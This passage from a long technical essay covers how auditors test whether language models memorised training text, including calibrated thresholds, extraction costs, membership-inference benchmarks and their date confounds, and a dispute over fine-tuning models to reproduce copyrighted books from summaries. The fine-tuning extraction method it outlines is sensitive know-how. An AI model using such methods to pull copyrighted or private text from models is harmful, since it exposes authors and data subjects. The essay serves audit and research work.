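Controls suggested that the threshold was very cautious. When the researchers ran the procedure on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came near the threshold. Elsewhere in the book, no suffix had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, even with an 800-token prefix. They also tested a book from Books3 on Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Text in four places passed the threshold, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack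 Obama, which Phi 4 had probably memorised from other sources.

In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with one for each book. They paired four books from Llama's training data with later books by the same authors. Each pair's threshold was the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any suffix in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold | Share of the book above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
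|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | None |

These thresholds are tiny because unseen prose is hard to predict for 50 tokens in a row. A probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of 0.38 per token, and 10⁻²⁷ to 0.29. Llama never exceeded these thresholds on the new prose in the later books. It did so in only one window of *Killer Instinct*, although that book was in its training data.

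The book thresholds have no known false-positive rate. Overlapping windows from one book aren't separate random draws, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply, and a different control book would have given a different maximum. But a somewhat higher threshold would hardly change the conclusion for the first three books, because most of the text that passed exceeded the threshold by a factor of at least 100,000.

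A single passage sets the threshold, so one memorised quotation in the control book could push it close to 1. The control book, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has probably memorised. Cooper and colleagues used an AI model to search for the origins of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before removal. They left quotations in the training books, so the shares in the table can include text that the model learned from other sources.

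A model's training cutoff can be uncertain. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study gives Llama 3.1's cutoff as July 2024, while the 2026 paper gives December 2023. Three of the four control books came out in 2025, after both dates. An auditor of a commercial model should leave a similar margin between the reported cutoff and the publication of the control texts.

### How many attempts it would take

A passage can pass the test and still be impossible to obtain in practice. If the model produces a passage with probability *p* on each independent attempt, Hayes and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed to see it at least once with confidence *c* is

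n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For 95% confidence and a small *p*, this is about 3/*p*.

| Probability per attempt | Where the figure comes from | Attempts for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | The Pythia suffix that the exact-match test missed | 17 |
| 0.1% | The fixed threshold in the 2025 book study | 2,995 |
| 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | The threshold for 50-token Wikipedia suffixes | About 337,000 |
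| 10⁻²¹ | The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* | About 3 × 10²¹ |

At a thousand per second, the attempts in the last row would take almost seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and can also be produced in a realistic number of attempts. Their example limit is 100,000, which is enough for passages with a probability of at least about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Because of that limit, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* counts as extractable.

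Cooper and colleagues also extracted text with beam search, which can take less computation than random sampling. It keeps many partial continuations at once and extends the most probable. With about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, it recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including some text that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed. But beam search compares token probabilities, so an auditor with text-only access can't run it.

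The difference between memorised and extractable text may matter in court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider that outcome unsatisfying as policy. If courts do rule this way, a publisher who shows that an article's probability is far above that of unseen text may have proved memorisation without proving that the model contains a copy in the legal sense.

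### What is lost with text alone

The Wikipedia and book scores are exact because the researchers read the probability of every token directly, which took only one pass through the model for each passage. An auditor who sees only the model's output text has to estimate those probabilities from repeated runs.

At the Wikipedia threshold of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, a passage needs about 337,000 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Testing all 10,000 candidates and controls this way would take about 3.4 billion runs. That would be enough to detect passages at the threshold, but not to measure their probabilities well enough to rank them. Pre-cutoff text in the controls probably made the threshold too high, and a more accurate, lower threshold would require even more runs.

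With a more practical 1,000 runs per passage, the auditor has a 63% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of one in a thousand. The chance is about 10% for one in ten thousand, and under 1% for a passage at the Wikipedia threshold. The auditor would therefore miss most of the passages that token probabilities would identify as memorised.

The conformal test is still valid, because the score can be the number of runs in which the passage appeared. Suppose a publisher runs each of 199 controls 20 times, and the model reproduces the passage at least once for six of them. At a 5% target, a candidate passes if its count exceeds the tenth-highest control count, which is zero here, so a single appearance is enough. The publisher must run every candidate the same number of times as the controls, since extra runs would give it extra chances to pass.

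The Wikipedia results give a rough idea of how much a test that uses only text would miss. Such a test can check whether the model's most probable continuation matches the actual suffix, provided the system can be set to choose the most probable token every time. For 50-token suffixes, this check found 0.74% of members, or 0.70% after subtracting the false-positive floor. A test using token probabilities found 2.64%, roughly four times as many, though at a slightly higher false-positive rate.

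Those figures come from a base model, and the chat format of a commercial system would probably lower them. Running the controls through the same chat system keeps the comparison fair, but it won't reveal memorised text that the format hides. The auditor also has to switch off any web search, or the system could find a control article online and copy it.

### Four groups of runs for a source audit

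These comparisons test for memorisation, but a source audit also involves a supplied document. To account for both, an auditor can run each member and matched control with and without the document. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A publisher takes 200 news articles that are probably in a model's training data and 199 from the same sections, published after the model's training cutoff. Each request gives an article's headline and opening sentence and asks for its main points. The publisher attaches the full article in one set of runs and omits it in the other. The publisher then counts the outputs that contain at least 40 consecutive words of the article, excluding the headline and opening sentence because they are in every request.

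| | With the article | Without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Probable members | 92 of 200 (46%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Matched controls | 80 of 199 (40%) | 2 of 199 (1%) |

When the model is not given the article, members and controls differ by eight percentage points. This difference estimates how much memorised text this request brings out beyond what ordinary prediction would produce. The conformal test uses the same comparison. Each of the 18 members has p = (1 + 2)/200, or 1.5%, and passes at a 5% target.

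When the model is given the article, the results for members and controls differ by six points. This difference estimates how much more the model copies when it may also remember the text, but with groups of this size it could easily be chance. The same comparison in the repeat-after-me experiment showed no difference, though memory may still have played a part.

In the controls, supplying the article raises the rate by 39 points. Since the model has no memory of these articles, this increase estimates how much verbatim text it copies from a document when the document is its only source.

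**Members with and without the article.** The 37-point increase comes from an ordinary context-removal test, which estimates how much the article adds for a model that may already have memorised it. Like any such test, it does not detect when the model copies passages that it could also have recited from memory.

Comparisons between members and controls are reliable only if the two groups are well matched. Older articles cover events that the web has since discussed at length, so the model may predict some of an article's wording from facts it learned from other coverage, without having memorised the article. The publisher can reduce this problem by choosing members and controls whose subjects attracted similar coverage, and by looking for wording that the facts don't dictate.

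If a model passes the test on an article without being given it, that is evidence that the model has memorised the passage, because models rarely score as well on articles they have never seen. The result doesn't show that the model recited the passage from memory when the article was attached, since it could have copied it from there.

Failing the test doesn't show whether the model has memorised an article, because this request may not bring out the memorised text. Failure therefore can't show that a matching passage in another answer came from the document. In the invented example, 182 of the 200 members fail, but the model might recite some of them after a different opening.

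The conformal test would not help on the runs with the article attached. The controls do almost as well as the members there, so every member that reproduced the text would have p = (1 + 80)/200, or about 40%, and none would pass. The result would be the same whether the model had copied the passages or recited them. To show that the wording came from the document, the publisher needs an altered-context test.

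## Checking audits against lists of training documents

The publisher in that example assumed that the model had been trained on its older articles but not its newer ones. To measure how often a membership test is right, researchers need more reliable labels of which documents were in the training data. They get these labels from training collections that developers have published, from parts of a collection that a developer kept out of training, or from publication dates.

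### Where the labels come from

If a developer publishes the training data, anyone can check whether a passage is a member by searching the data for the passage and its near-copies. But non-members have to come from other sources, so they may be a different kind of text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) took members from Dolma, the training data of the first OLMo models, and non-members from Paloma, a set of evaluation texts. Dolma's developers had excluded passages that overlapped with Paloma, so the labels are probably correct, but a test might separate the two groups by style alone.

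Holding back a random portion of the dataset from training avoids this problem. The Pile is divided into a training set, which was used to train the Pythia models, and a test set. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) built the MIMIR benchmark by taking members from the training set and non-members from the test set, separately for Wikipedia, GitHub and five other sources. The two groups therefore cover the same period and kinds of text.

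Held-back text is a weak comparison because it repeats training text, and attempts to remove the repetition can introduce a new difference between the two sets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how in *CheckMIABench*. When a collection contains two copies of a rare document, cleaning removes one if both land in the training set but keeps both if they land in the test set, because it compares the test set only with the training set. They cite earlier work in which a simple classifier, without using a language model, reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits cleaned this way.

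Dates are the only option for models whose training data is secret. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduces the WikiMIA benchmark, which contains 394 Wikipedia pages about events, created after 1 January 2023, and 394 pages from before 2017. A model released in 2022 can't have trained on the newer pages. But the two groups are from different periods, and the labels become unreliable as developers release new models. Janicki and colleagues chose not to use WikiMIA because some of the models they tested came out in late 2024 and might have trained on the newer pages.

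### Telling old text from new without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much the dates reveal about membership in the training data. They trained classifiers to separate members from non-members using only the texts, without running the model being audited. Such a "blind" classifier can't detect what a model has learned, so it should do no better than guessing on a sound benchmark.

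The main classifier was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. It was trained on 80% of WikiMIA and tested on the rest. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it correctly identified 94.7% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published test that used a language model. Even a rule that checked only the dates in a page, and classed it as a member if it mentioned none later than 2022, identified 52.3%.

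| Benchmark | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against the first month after the cutoff | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, the month before the cutoff against the month after | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

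BookMIA, also from Shi, Ajith and colleagues, has excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. A classifier might do well by learning characters' names, so Das and colleagues repeated the experiment with no author's books in both the training and test sets. The AUC fell to 0.803, which is still far above guessing.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff greatly reduces the difference between them but doesn't remove it. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to a computer-vision conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and the conference's deadline was the same month.

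A blind classifier's success shows that the published tests could have been detecting dates, but doesn't prove that they were. Duan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They kept the same model (Pythia 12B) and the same Wikipedia members, but replaced the held-back non-members with pages created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of their best test rose from 0.579 to 0.796. A test based only on the probability the model assigned to the text rose from 0.516 to 0.680, although nobody had trained it to recognise dates. New names and terms make recent text harder for an older model to predict.

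The same effect could lower the threshold in Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test and so produce extra false positives, because their controls were also newer than the candidates. But the age gap in that test was much smaller, at most about four years rather than longer and open-ended, and the old text that had slipped into the controls raised the threshold.

### Results on matched data

Duan and colleagues ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using MIMIR, where dates can't help distinguish training documents from other documents. The largest model's AUCs ranged from 0.511 to 0.558 on text from the whole Pile. Only GitHub code gave AUCs above 0.6.

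Wang and colleagues found a better way to divide the data, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model that some developers save during training. Developers shuffle a training collection before use, so at any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, chance alone decided which texts had already been used (members) and which were still to come (non-members). The developers cleaned the whole collection before shuffling it, so the cleaning can't have treated the two groups differently.

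They applied this to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505, so the groups were well matched. Six published tests scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. Wang and colleagues note that stronger attacks can succeed, but these require training many models for comparison, which is far beyond what an outside auditor could do.

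Newer models give somewhat better results. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used the public training data of OLMo 2. They kept a text as a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams (sequences of 13 consecutive units of text) appeared in that data. They then searched for members with similar word frequencies and lengths, and with similar dates and quality where possible. Blind classifiers scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text.

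The average AUC was 0.58 across 15 tests that need no labelled examples, run on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best test, one of the oldest and simplest, scored 0.68. It compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how far a file-compression program can shrink that text, so it needs token probabilities. Two tests that instead question the model and assess its written answers each averaged 0.49.

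Results varied widely between kinds of text. The more effective tests had a mean AUC of 0.50 on academic papers and 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Repetition in the training data doesn't explain this. The mean AUC was 0.62 on ordinary web pages, which appeared nine times each on average, and 0.74 on worked solutions to harder mathematics problems, which appeared only 1.5 times each. An error rate measured on one kind of text may therefore be badly wrong for another.

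Part of the 0.68 may come from the filter, which required non-members to share little text with the training data but did not require members to be equally distinct from the rest of it. A blind classifier can't detect that difference because it is given only the texts, not the training data. When Duan and colleagues applied a similar filter to MIMIR's non-members, the AUC of a probability test on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666.

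Shi, Xiang and colleagues also tried members chosen at random instead of matched ones. This changed individual AUCs by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31, so a researcher can't correct a score from a badly matched benchmark by subtracting a standard amount.

A model may have memorised some of its training text even if a membership test has an AUC near 0.5. Cooper and colleagues found that about 2.6% of Wikipedia members (passages in the training data) stood out from nearly all unseen text. If those passages rank above every non-member and the other 97.4% rank at random, the AUC is 0.026 × 1 + 0.974 × 0.5, or about 0.51. Membership tests do poorly on average because models memorise little of what they train on. For an auditor with one suspicious passage, the share of members identified at a very low false-positive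 rate is more useful than the AUC.

### The experiment behind the attribution blind spot

Yu and colleagues used membership labels to study how models behave when given a document they may have been trained on. They took 125 WikiMIA passages labelled as members and 125 labelled as non-members, each 128 tokens long. Nine open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families each continued every passage twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it.

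The researchers measured how much the two runs' continuations differed in meaning, how far their token probabilities diverged, and how far the internal state at the last token moved in selected layers (successive stages of the model's computation). They reduced the movement in each layer to a single number. A simple classifier then used these measurements to predict whether the passage was a member.

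| Measurements | Mean AUC over nine models |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the outputs and token probabilities | 0.579 |
| Internal states | 0.833 |
| All three | 0.836 |

The first row often interests outside auditors most, but it includes token probabilities, so it isn't a result for text-only access. It also uses only a few summary figures, so a more detailed comparison of the outputs might do better. The gap between the first two rows shows that the internal states contained much more information about the labels, but it is hard to know what the labels stand for.

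Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels record membership, not where an output came from. For these models, the labels may be wrong even about membership. Shi, Ajith and colleagues published WikiMIA in October 2023, so its non-members are pages created in the first ten months of that year. All nine models came out in 2024, and the earlier of the two reported cutoffs for Llama 3.1 is December 2023, so the models may have been trained on those pages. Yu and colleagues instead describe the non-members as passages from copies of Wikipedia made after 1 February 2018. If they are right, the problem is worse, because such pages were available for years before the developers trained these models.

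Both groups may therefore have been in the training data. A classifier could still separate them by age, as the blind classifiers did, since a model's internal states contain a lot of information about the text it is reading. Other websites have also had longer to copy the older pages, so the models may have learned them better. In that case, the classifier would be detecting how often a page appeared in the training data rather than whether it appeared at all.

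#### The collapse on MIMIR

Yu and colleagues also ran three of the models on the Wikipedia part of MIMIR. The AUC fell to between 0.485 and 0.552, which is close to guessing. They say this is because MIMIR's members and non-members come from different collections, so membership is "confounded with corpus origin". One appendix describes the members as documents from the Pile and the non-members as Wikipedia pages and patents, but another describes both groups as Wikipedia articles.

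The second description is correct. Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the Pile's Wikipedia text and varied only whether an article was in the training set or the test set. The proposed explanation would also predict the opposite result, because if only one group had contained patents, a classifier could have separated the groups easily and the AUC would have gone up.

We would expect this collapse if the WikiMIA result reflected dates, because dates don't differ between MIMIR's two groups. But it could also have happened because both groups were in the training data. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes MIMIR as designed for models trained on the Pile, and the developers of these three models have not said that they used the Pile. They probably trained on all of Wikipedia, including the articles in the Pile's test set. In that case, even a perfect membership test would score 0.5.

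That defence casts doubt on the method's main result. If both MIMIR groups were in the training data, both WikiMIA groups probably were too, and a perfect membership test should have scored 0.5 on WikiMIA as well. Instead, the method scored well where the groups differed in age and near chance where they did not. Age, or something correlated with it, is the most likely explanation, although these experiments can't settle it.

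#### Whether the controls rule out dates

The researchers' main safeguard was a same-topic control. They paired each member with the non-member closest to it in meaning, which raised the average similarity from 0.32 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is identical. The AUC changed by at most 0.058 on the three models tested, to between 0.726 and 0.921. This is good evidence that the classifier was not relying only on topic. The control doesn't rule out reliance on dates, because the matching non-members came from the same newer group. A page about a football final from before 2017 might be paired with one about a final in 2023, and the classifier could still tell them apart by the years mentioned.

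The other controls also can't rule out that the classifier was recognising dates. Shuffling the labels brought the AUC back to about 0.5, which shows that the classifier wasn't fitting noise, but a classifier that recognised dates would also fail on shuffled labels. The result barely changed across four different prompts, but that would also be true of a classifier that recognised dates. Adding random noise to layers 4 to 8 of one Qwen model cut the AUC by about 0.4, which shows that the signal depends on those layers but not whether it comes from dates.

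Yu and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA, which they describe as a split between books inside and outside the Books3 collection. But Shi, Ajith and colleagues built BookMIA as another split by date, and they chose the books in one group because a model had memorised them. In a further variant, Yu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose which movements of the internal states to measure, and the AUC rose to between 0.97 and 0.98 on three models. Those figures are probably too high, because 100 of the 250 passages used to measure the AUC had also been used to make that choice.

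A blind classifier run on the same 250 passages would have shown how accurately they can be classified from their text alone. A stronger check would be to repeat the experiment on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using the matched texts from *OLMo-Detect*. Until someone does this, the difference between 0.58 and 0.84 is weak evidence that internal states contain signs of memorisation that are missing from the outputs.

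### When non-members contain training text

New articles contain old text because they quote speeches, reuse background paragraphs and reprint press releases. Other sites also repost old articles with new dates. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-back Wikipedia texts also appeared in the Pile's training set. The average was 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for GitHub code. Many of these matches are stock phrases, which a model would predict anyway, but some are passages it could have memorised.

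In a calibrated test, such passages raise the threshold, which usually makes the auditor more cautious. With 199 controls and a 5% target, a candidate must beat the tenth-highest control. If six controls contain memorised text and occupy the top six places, the candidate must beat the fourth-highest of the 193 clean controls. A clean non-member would do that 4 times in 194, or about 2% of the time instead of the planned 5%.

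The effect is strongest when the target is low. With 999 controls and a target of 0.1%, the highest-scoring control sets the threshold, so a single reprinted speech among the controls can prevent almost any candidate from passing. Discarding every control that shares text with the training data may leave controls that match the candidates poorly, which can cause extra false positives. An auditor who removes overlapping text from the controls should apply the same rule to the candidates.

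Contamination also distorts studies of how well tests work. If a test correctly recognises a memorised quotation in a "non-member", the result is counted as a false positive, which lowers the AUC. This may have affected one of the two datasets used by Janicki and colleagues, which compared December 2020 versions of Wikipedia articles with April 2025 versions of the same articles. Any paragraph that editors hadn't changed would be in both groups, so the text-only tests might have scored near 0.5 on that dataset even if they could detect memorisation. The other dataset, of arXiv papers, didn't have this problem.

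In a source audit, the error can overstate a test's accuracy as well as understate it. Suppose a researcher gives a model an article published after its cutoff and labels every copied passage as coming from the document. If one passage repeats an agency report from five years earlier, the model could have recited it from memory, so the label may be wrong. If it is, a test that correctly attributes the passage to memory loses a point, while a test that attributes everything to the document gains one.

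### What source audits would need

A membership list labels each document by whether it was in the training data, while a source audit makes a claim about where a passage in one output came from. A validation set for these audits would have to record everything in the model's context for each request, and whether the model can produce the passage when the document is not in its context. It would also need to include text that the model was trained on but did not memorise, because a membership list doesn't distinguish this from text the model can recite.

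The constructed source labels described earlier are a start. Yu and colleagues also suggest intervening on a model's internal states and comparing against human judgements of which source the model relied on.

Random assignment would deal with the problem of dates. The developer of an open model could remove near-copies from a collection of articles and then choose at random which half to train on. A blind classifier should then do no better than chance at identifying which half an article belonged to. An auditor could attribute distinctive wording in the model's output to the prompt if it came from a held-back article, and to memory if it came from a training article that was not in the prompt.

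The set would also have to be large. Yu and colleagues used 125 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about one wrongly flagged passage. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a researcher would need about 300 non-members with no false positives. Each kind of text would need its own 300, because results vary so much between academic papers and mathematics problems.

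Articles that are both memorised and in the prompt would still have no true label. They belong in the set because they are common in practice, but they can only be used to check whether a test returns "undetermined" or names a source without evidence.

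## Paraphrase and near-copies

Every test for memorised text needs a rule for when an output counts as a copy. The simplest rule is an exact match, but the wording can change in the model's output, the auditor's prompt or the training data, and each change causes a different error.

Suppose a local newspaper printed the sentence "The ferry left the harbour at dawn with forty passengers, three dogs and a piano that nobody had paid for."

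A model that has memorised the sentence may reword it. When asked about the sailing, it might write, "At daybreak the boat sailed with forty people, three dogs and a piano for which no one had paid." Exact matching misses the reworded version, so the auditor undercounts what came from memory.

The prompt can also supply the wording. An auditor who doesn't want to quote the article might ask for a sentence about a ferry's departure from the harbour at dawn, mentioning a piano, three dogs and forty passengers. A model that had never seen the article could easily write "The ferry left the harbour at dawn with forty passengers, three dogs and a piano". That matches the article's first 15 words, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised them.

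The training data may contain only a changed version of a text. For example, a newspaper may have kept its site out of the data, but a blog in the data copied one of its sentences with "port" for "harbour" and "travellers" for "passengers". If the model recites the blog's version, an exact comparison with the newspaper's sentence will miss it. Searching the training data for the newspaper's exact sentence also finds nothing, so a researcher may label the article a non-member and count a correct detection as a false positive.

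### Measuring a match

The table compares the newspaper's sentence with four others, using four measures.

| Sentence | Longest shared run | Shared three-word sequences | Edit similarity | Details repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blog's version | 10 words | 67% | 0.90 | 5 of 5 |
| The model's rewording | 5 words | 18% | 0.40 | 5 of 5 |
| A report of another event: "The coach left the depot at dawn with forty passengers, two guides and a driver who had not slept." | 5 words | 18% | 0.55 | 2 of 5 |
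| A rival paper's report: "Nobody had paid for the piano on the dawn ferry, which also carried forty people and three dogs." | 4 words | 13% | 0.00 | 5 of 5 |

The second measure is the share of a sentence's three-word sequences that also appear in the original. Edit similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sentence into the other, and n is the number of words in the longer sentence. The last column, a simple measure of meaning, shows how many of five details a sentence repeats: the ferry, dawn, forty passengers, three dogs and the unpaid-for piano.

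All four measures detect the blog's version. The model's rewording is harder to detect, because the unrelated sentence about the coach scores the same on two measures and higher on edit similarity. On those three measures, any threshold loose enough to catch the rewording also flags the sentence about the coach.

Counting details separates the rewording from the coach, but the rival reporter, who never read the article, gets a full score. A model could also have learned about the piano from other coverage. Matching by meaning therefore shows that a model knows about an event, which is weaker evidence of memorisation than knowing one article's wording.

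Ippolito, Tramer and colleagues argue in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that definitions based on exact matches are too restrictive and miss subtler forms of memorisation. This is a good reason to loosen the match, but doing so also raises the scores of text the model has never seen.

*Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of research papers, without subtitles, and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement in meaning with a summary of the real paper. The average score was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for papers from December. The drop suggests that Claude had not seen most of the later papers. It presumably still scored above 50 on average because a title reveals a lot about a paper. *Priced Guidance* excluded papers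 with scores of 80 or more as possibly memorised. A threshold of 50 would probably have excluded many papers that Claude had never seen.

Measures based on wording can have a much lower floor. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) asked 21 models to recite the background sections of papers published after nearly all of the models' training cutoffs. It scored the responses with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The average was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because most models said they did not know the papers, and a refusal shares few words with the original text. One old model made up reference lists instead and scored as high as 0.17 on them.

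An auditor can still use a loose measure by setting its threshold with matched controls, as in the conformal test. But if unseen text often scores 50, only text that scores well above 50 can be flagged, and the test may miss much of the reworded text that the looser measure was meant to catch.

### The *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* dispute

A dispute over copyrighted books turns on both loose matching and leaky prompts. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books when given only plot summaries. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 as follows:

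1. Split a book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. Have GPT-4o summarise each excerpt in about half as many words, keeping the order of the sentences.
2. Fine-tune a model to expand such summaries into the original text, using either other books by the same author or only books by Haruki Murakami.
3. Give the fine-tuned model summaries of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data, and collect 100 attempts at each excerpt.
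4. Mark every word of the book that falls in a run of at least five consecutive words shared with any attempt. Leave out five-word runs that also appear in the summary.

A book's coverage is the share of its words that are marked. The researchers measured coverage for 81 books on each of the three models, giving 243 book-model pairs. Because the fine-tuning data did not include the tested book, they conclude that the matching text came from the models' original training. Some single attempts contained more than 460 consecutive words of a book.

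In the control experiments, GPT-4o without fine-tuning had an average coverage of 7.4% and never wrote more than 26 words of a book in a row. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced far less copying. The researchers attribute this difference to real novels reactivating text that the models had memorised.

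Cooper published a critique in September 2026, after people considering copyright lawsuits asked him about the paper. He accepts that the longest runs are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text, but he objects to the coverage figures.

#### Five-word matches

Five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37. Coverage also pools matches from text about 100 times as long as the book. If one attempt includes a five-word phrase that occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered.

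Cooper found 24 pairs with coverage between 20% and 51% in which no attempt contained more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. The results for GPT-4o fine-tuned on Murakami show that coverage is a poor indicator of whether a model has copied long passages.

| Book | Coverage | Longest run in one attempt | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
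| *American Gods* | 49.4% | 181 words | 90 |
| *The Client* | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | 38.0% | 17 words | 0 |

*American Gods* and *The Client* have almost the same coverage, but only *American Gods* has long runs. If the model had memorised 47% of *The Client*, it would probably have reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of an excerpt in 100 attempts at each. Most of that coverage probably comes from common phrases and the summaries instead.

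Cooper complained that the paper did not report how long the matches were. The current version does, although it doesn't cite his critique, and Liu and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate reply. Matches of five to nine words account for 76.6% of the covered words in the tests with Murakami and 89.8% in the tests with books by the same author. Matches of 50 words or more account for 5.6% and 1.7%, which, multiplied by the average coverage, is roughly 3% and 0.6% of a typical book.

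The books behind those averages differ widely. Runs of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of *Coraline* on GPT-4o and 41.6% of *Sapiens* on Gemini, so for these books the claim of extensive memorisation holds even at a much stricter threshold.

#### Summaries that leak the wording

The summaries give the model names, events and distinctive words in their original order. Leaving out five-word runs that appear in the summary doesn't prevent matches that the model reassembles from shorter pieces. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book and counts as memorised. Cooper also found that the released code prompts GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order, which makes such matches more likely.

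In the current version of the paper, Liu and colleagues analyse this problem by measuring how much each summary overlaps with its excerpt. On average, a summary contained 20% of the content words and 57% of the proper names in its excerpt. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no correlation between this overlap and the longest run that the model reproduced, with all correlations within 0.09 of zero.

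This is good evidence that leakage doesn't explain the long runs, but Cooper had already conceded that. The analysis uses only the longest match for each excerpt, so it doesn't test whether leakage explains the short runs that make up most of the coverage.

#### The missing control

Cooper mainly asks for a test on books published after the models were trained. Coverage of those books would show how much common phrases and leaky summaries produce together. The current version still has no such test, but it adds two comparisons with unrelated books. The table gives average coverage for the 30 books in the same-author tests. The second figure is an average of the baselines the paper lists for each book.

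| Text compared with the book | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| The full text of an unrelated book | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning, given summaries of the book | 7.0% |
| Fine-tuned models, given summaries of an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| Fine-tuned models, given summaries of the book | 35.2% |

The 0.9% and 11.1% comparisons rule out common phrases as the whole explanation for the scores. They don't rule out leakage from the summary, because the model didn't see a summary of the book being scored in either one. The 24-point gap between 11.1% and 35.2% may therefore come from memory, leakage or both, although Liu and colleagues conclude from the comparisons that their scores reflect genuine memorisation.

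GPT-4o without fine-tuning is too low a baseline, so its score of only 7.0% when given the right summaries doesn't show that leakage is small. The fine-tuned models scored higher than that even when writing about a different book. Fine-tuning on novels probably makes a model's prose more like other novels, and so more likely to match them by chance. It may also make the model better at turning a summary back into the author's phrasing, as Cooper suggests.

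The machine-written stories raise the same difficulty. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on them raised its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. Cooper points out that the same 19.4% can't count as almost no extraction in a control and as a fifth of a book memorised in the main results. Fine-tuning on Murakami gave 72.3% coverage of the same book and a run of 425 words, so memory must explain a good part of that result, though the control can't show how much.

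#### What remains of the claim

The strongest evidence against leakage is that the models often recited the wrong part of a book. Of GPT-4o's runs longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from an excerpt other than the one summarised, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. A summary is unlikely to leak 20 consecutive words of a passage it doesn't describe.

Agreement between the models is weaker evidence of memorisation. Books with high coverage on one model also had high coverage on the others, with correlations of at least 0.90, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. But all three models received the same summaries, so leakage from the summaries would also produce agreement.

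The paper therefore shows that fine-tuning can bring out long memorised passages and that these make up much of the text of a few books, but not that the models memorised 35% or 49% of an average book.

Cooper also disputes the paper's suggestion that readers could use such outputs in place of the books. A reader would need the book to write the summaries, and again to pick out the matching fragments and put them in order. He estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500 for the 81 books, or roughly $140 per book. These objections matter for claims of lost sales, but not for whether the model contains memorised text.

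### Completing text that researchers removed

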